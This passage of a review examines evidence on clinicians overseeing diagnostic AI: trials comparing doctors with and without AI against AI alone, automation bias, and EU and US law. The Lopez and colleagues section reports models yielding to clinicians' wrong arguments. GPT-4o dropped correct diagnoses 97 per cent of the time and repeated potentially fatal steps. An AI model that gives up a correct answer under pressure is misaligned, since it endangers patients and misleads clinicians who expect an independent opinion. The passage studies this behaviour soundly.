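Later experiments have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed clinicians only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have raised their accuracy.

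*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which some of the AI's advice was wrong. In it, 101 American radiologists, randomly divided into four groups, each assessed 20 difficult cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, now an old language model, in different forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list did not clearly do better than those without AI.

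Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice only weakly support their conclusion that the step-by-step arguments helped radiologists notice the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time with the step-by-step argument and about 31 per cent with the plain diagnosis. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it argued step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. Where the AI's advice was equally good in every format, the step-by-step argument had no significant effect, but another analysis that allowed for whether the advice was correct still favoured it.

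The ranked list is the more worrying result. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis between 63 and 80 per cent of the time. The exact percentages are unreliable because the AI made only a handful of errors in each format, and not always on the same cases. Still, the list resembles the way doctors normally work through possible diagnoses, and that familiarity may have made bad advice easier to accept. If the same happens with models that experts have helped to build, greater credibility could do harm whenever such a model is wrong.

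### Patients

Patients usually can't judge a model's reasons, so they have to rely on other signs of credibility. Many are wary of medical AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6 per cent of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what would change patients' minds. The researchers asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs. The researchers randomly varied the AI's performance, its training data, its approvals and whether a clinician was present, so they could calculate how much each feature changed the probability of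 choosing a visit, averaged over the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
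| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that performance mattered more to people than having a clinician present, but this depends on the range of performance compared. The 32.5-point effect of performance is the difference between an AI better than a specialist and one worse than a general practitioner, and few hospitals would knowingly use the worse one. The difference between an AI better than a specialist and one as good as a general practitioner is 13.4 points, which is less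 than the effect of a clinician's presence. So if every available system were at least as good as a general practitioner, the clinician's presence would probably matter more to patients than the remaining differences in performance.

These results are about clinicians' involvement when an AI is used, and the survey didn't ask whether people would trust an AI more if doctors had helped to build it. The survey also can't show how many people would refuse an AI diagnosis, because respondents had to choose between visits that all involved AI. And people may want a clinician in the room for reasons other than checking the AI, such as to ask about the treatment. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to oversee an AI system during a visit, so their presence could reassure patients without making the diagnosis safer.

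The respondents' reaction to poor training data is another reason not to treat patients' acceptance as a measure of quality. In some descriptions, the AI had been trained on data from people who were disproportionately white, male and wealthy. Respondents were no less likely to choose those visits than visits with no information about the data. They may have assumed that undisclosed data would be just as bad, or not realised that such data could make the diagnosis less accurate for them.

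## Whether a clinician with AI does better than AI alone

Patients like to have a clinician present when an AI makes the diagnosis, but that doesn't show that the clinician makes the diagnosis more accurate. Many studies that seem to settle the matter compare clinicians with and without AI. If the clinicians with AI do better, the AI is useful to them, but it might have done better still on its own. To find out, researchers have to test the AI alone on the same cases. Even then they may not learn whether patients benefit, since a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to better treatment.

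Supporters of augmentation and supporters of automation can cite the same study. In one trial with written cases, doctors scored 75 per cent on their own and up to 85 per cent with AI, while the AI alone scored at least 87 per cent.

### Mammography in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

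*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table also includes the number of readings from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of trials and experiments, and the counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

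| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | Standard workload |

The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes an increase of up to 18 per cent, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, although news reports said that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), though the paper reports this only as a description.

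The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many of the 65 were of each kind.

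MASAI had no AI-only group. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial shows that AI can replace much of the second reading, but it didn't test what would happen without the first. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing professionals with AI, which is true, but it isn't evidence against replacing them either. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so the extra cancers could be due to either. It used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

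Evidence on AI alone comes from weaker studies. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had an AUC of 0.87 on standard mammograms in reader experiments, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the original readings from real screening programmes, the two performed about equally. Radiologists may do better at work than in experiments, where they often lack the patient's earlier mammograms. In the English data used to test CoDoC, AI alone did slightly worse than the normal process with two readers.

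England launched a larger trial in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

AI also helps doctors find growths in the bowel. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when using AI and 40.4 per cent without it. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the trial didn't follow patients to see who developed cancer. As in mammography, the AI points to a spot that the doctor can check at a glance.

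### Language models and written cases

A suggested diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

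The researchers suggested that doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but didn't test these explanations. In a later trial on treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 percentage points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the doctors with GPT-4 still didn't outperform GPT-4 alone.

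Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors and AI work together. They used the same written cases as the 2024 trial and set up GPT-4 to give its own analysis and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. They randomly assigned 70 doctors either to see the AI's analysis at the start or to answer before consulting it. The second group's initial answers were used to measure how doctors performed without AI.

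*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing CORA's answers and sources.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
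|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the published counts) |

Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it, but they scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could easily have missed a gap of a few points. They give the AI's score as 90 per cent in their summary and 87 per cent in their results.

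The AI scored about the same in the 2024 and 2025 trials, but the doctors who used it did much better in 2025. This suggests that the new way of working helped, although the 2025 doctors may also have been more used to AI. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This counts against the idea that clinicians should always form their own view beforehand. When doctors were steered towards the AI's answer on these cases, that answer was usually right.

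In all these trials the AI alone had the highest score. Newer systems may have widened the gap. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that a new Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That result can't show whether adding a doctor would make the system more or less accurate.

### When a doctor can improve on the AI

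The counts in Chanda and colleagues' paper make it possible to work out where the doctors lost ground. There were 736 answers in all.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The doctors got 608 answers right (82.6 per cent). They would have got 644 (87.5 per cent) if they had always followed CORA, and 692 (94.0 per cent) if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it. So the doctors knew some things that CORA didn't, but they couldn't reliably tell when to trust themselves.

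When only CORA was right, doctors switched to its answer 110 times and kept their own wrong answer 61 times. When only the doctor was right, they kept their answer 31 times and switched to CORA's 17 times. In six more cases, both were right at first, but the doctor then changed to a wrong answer. Overall, the doctors got 31 cases right that they would have got wrong by always following CORA, and got 67 wrong that they would have got right.

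Leaving aside oddities like those six cases, doctors with AI beat AI alone only if

r × D > (1 − a) × M,

where D is the number of cases that only the doctor gets right and M is the number that only the AI gets right. The share of the D cases in which the doctor holds out is r, and a is the share of the M cases in which the doctor accepts the AI's answer. With these numbers, even a doctor who never gave in to a wrong answer (r = 1) would have to accept more than 72 per cent of CORA's corrections. The doctors accepted 64 per cent.

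The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If only the AI were right in 200 cases and only the doctor were right in 20, even a doctor who never gave in to a wrong answer would have to accept more than 90 per cent of the AI's corrections to do better than the AI alone. A doctor might accept that many, but would then probably accept many of the AI's wrong answers too.

Citations made doctors more likely to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong. When only CORA was right, doctors switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent if they didn't. When only the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 where they didn't. These last two samples are small. The doctors also judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because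 they had already accepted CORA's answer.

### From written cases to patients

When a language model is tested on a written case, somebody has already done much of a doctor's work by questioning and examining the patient, ordering useful tests and leaving out most of what didn't matter. At the bedside, a doctor has to decide what to ask and notice when an answer doesn't fit. The scoring may also favour language models because it gives points for setting out evidence for and against each diagnosis. The models do this fluently, while a busy doctor may not bother to write it all down. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such tests to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning without covering the breadth of practice. Doctors have to pass exams before they can practise, so the results count for something, but passing an exam isn't enough to qualify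 a person to treat patients.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large trials with real patients. The trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without a language model that read their notes as they wrote them and warned of possible mistakes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

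Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (margin of error: 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 of the 1,489 patients were in the AI group. AI may have helped a little, but the margin of error is too wide to confirm it.

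Officers with AI wrote clearly better notes, in which experts were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The better notes didn't measurably benefit patients, perhaps because most people with common infections recover anyway. A trial large enough to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would need more than 100,000 patients.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings. They considered 92 per cent of the advice appropriate or mostly appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 20 per cent of it, partly followed 57 per cent and ignored the rest. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in 28 per cent of cases. This underuse of the advice is the opposite of automation bias, and it may have hidden some of the AI's potential benefit. The officers may also have known things about their patients that weren't in the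 notes. The trial had no AI-only group, which would have been hard to include because somebody had to examine the patients.

### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic above, because a person working with a strong AI has few mistakes to catch and many correct answers they could wrongly change.

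The clinical analyses have similar results. Feuerriegel, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, summarises 15 studies of language models with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Doctors with AI were more accurate than doctors without it by 0.20 standard deviations, a modest gain that would move an average doctor from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of unassisted doctors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also looked at studies that included AI alone, and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary, as most such reviews do.

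UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study that did find a clear advantage over AI alone. Researchers took more than 2,000 written cases, for which doctors had given about 40,000 lists of diagnoses, and had five language models diagnose the same cases. They then combined the answers by calculation. Groups containing both doctors and models were more accurate than doctors or models alone.

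That is good evidence that doctors and AI make different mistakes. It is not evidence for having a doctor review the AI's output, because a formula combined their answers, and no doctor saw the AI's answer or decided whether to follow it. Using this method in a hospital would save doctors no time, because they would still have to diagnose every case independently.

### When the clinician steers the AI

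The formula worked on answers that doctors and models had produced separately. In a conversation, each can influence the other. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's reasoning changes the AI's. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Some models ran with several amounts of reasoning, which made 21 configurations. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

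- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps.
- The model saw the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The models were told to analyse the case independently and not to copy the clinician, but expert reasoning still made all 21 configurations more likely to list the right diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Flawed reasoning reduced that likelihood by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21.

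The 20-point gain overstates how much experts help, because the expert's list contained the answer. A model that copied the list would have improved too, and the researchers couldn't separate copying from better reasoning. This problem doesn't affect the loss from flawed advice.

The effect varied widely between models. Flawed reasoning lowered the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed. GPT-5's score fell by 10.4 points without extra reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it. Clinicians also rated how much harm each of the bad next steps could do. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the potentially fatal ones at least once, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, both with the most reasoning.

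In another test, a simulated clinician argued with AI models about their diagnoses. GPT-4o accepted every correction when it was wrong, but gave up a correct diagnosis 97 per cent of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 6 to 7 per cent of the time, but accepted only about a quarter of valid corrections. A hospital that wants a model to catch doctors' mistakes would prefer GPT-5, but its doctors would find it hard to correct the model's own mistakes.

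Some doctors in the 2025 trial gave the AI their own answers before getting its second opinion. When Lopez and colleagues reran those cases, GPT-4o repeated at least three of the doctor's diagnoses in 8 per cent of its answers if it had not seen them and in 79 per cent if it had. Such agreement partly reflects the doctor's own input, so it is not independent confirmation.

Hospitals can reduce the problem with fairly simple measures. Doctors can record their own view without showing it to the AI, which keeps the two opinions independent. In three of the models, adding a sentence in which the clinician said they were unsure recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses. The researchers also tried keeping only the next steps that a model recommended in more than half of its 20 attempts. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 per cent on average and kept 73 per cent of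 the helpful ones, but it requires running the model 20 times. Nobody tested whether any of these measures improved doctors' final decisions.

### How review fails

A clinician can catch the AI's mistakes only by disagreeing with it when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so experience gave only partial protection. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient depended on the result, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

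An AI can also mislead clinicians when it marks nothing. Ten British readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find, much as clinicians in the deferral experiment may have done when the model gave no answer.

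Training doesn't remove automation bias. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who saw deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The bias may also have less to do with machines than its name implies. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

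Reviewing AI output carefully takes time. In the trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 spent about 119 seconds longer on each case, which would add about an hour a day for a doctor with 30 patients. A hospital that adopts AI to save time will be tempted to cut this hour. If it does, its reviewers will have to approve outputs they haven't properly checked.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

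This was an observational study, and the doctors didn't alternate between periods with and without AI. The mix of patients may also have changed. If doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would fall without any loss of skill. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last. If a loss of skill is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong, because the AI may more than make up for it the rest of the time.

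Even skilled reviewers cannot see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning model made by Epic, a medical records company, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and was wrong in 88 per cent of its alerts. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, and missed cases produced no alert, so they could not easily tell how badly the model was performing.

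### Is oversight mostly symbolic?

In June 2026, *The Lancet* published a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues arguing that requiring a human in the loop during use reassures people more than it protects them. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) includes its summary and some extracts. The viewpoint makes three arguments. AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that individual reviewers can't counter. A single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Clinicians don't have the time or institutional support to question the AI's output, especially in poorer countries with very large numbers of patients.

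Some good evidence supports the argument about inequality. An American algorithm for choosing patients for extra care used past medical spending as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. When researchers simulated a version that measured illness directly, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Someone who questioned the use of spending as the label during development might have noticed the problem, which a doctor could hardly have seen from one patient's score.

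"Symbolic" is too strong as a general description, though. The doctors who used CORA kept 31 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted, and the Kenyan officers rejected or altered most of the serious warnings they received. Both groups were reviewing the AI's output, but not well enough for the doctors to beat the AI or for the officers to make full use of it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one of several contributors to a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to take more legal responsibility. Others propose more modest changes. How a system presents its advice can matter, as Spitzer and colleagues found with radiologists. But better presentation can also make wrong advice more convincing, as citations may have done with CORA.

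Hospitals can also ask clinicians to review fewer cases more carefully. In an hour, a doctor can spend one minute on each of 60 outputs or four minutes on each of 15. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, recommend basing the amount of oversight on how much harm a mistake could do. Oversight based on harm is easier to arrange than deferral based on the AI's uncertainty, because a hospital usually knows which decisions are dangerous even when it can't tell which answers are wrong.

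The most useful response may be to measure how well clinicians catch the AI's errors. A hospital could mix cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI advice into a clinician's normal work and count how many errors the clinician catches. If a radiologist caught 35 of 50, the true rate would probably lie between about 56 and 81 per cent. That estimate is rough, but most hospitals have no estimate at all. The test should also include correct advice, because a clinician who rejected everything would catch every error. The hospital would have to tell staff that such tests take place and make sure the false advice never reached a patient. Sánchez similarly proposes recording how often clinicians overrule the AI and testing how well they work without it.

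### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI for diagnosis, patient management and medical devices as "high-risk", as Bignami and colleagues explain. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with suitable training and authority.

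The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every output, so it leaves some room for selective review and even for full automation of individual cases. It also does little to define how good the oversight has to be. A hospital could have trained staff, a stop button and a record of approvals, and still have reviewers who catch few mistakes.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including most medical devices.

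American law depends more directly on the clinician's role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that reads scans, or that makes a diagnosis without a clinician, generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, as the eye-screening system IDx-DR did.

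The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review a recommendation will do so. The experiments on wrong advice make that doubtful, particularly when the software gives persuasive reasons. A more accurate system that doesn't explain its recommendations may face stricter rules than a less accurate one that does, even if clinicians follow both equally often.

Courts have not yet settled who is liable when a clinician and an AI make a mistake together. Malpractice law usually asks whether a doctor met the customary standard of care, but there is no settled custom for using AI. Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows wrong advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring it. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have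 played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the AI made it.
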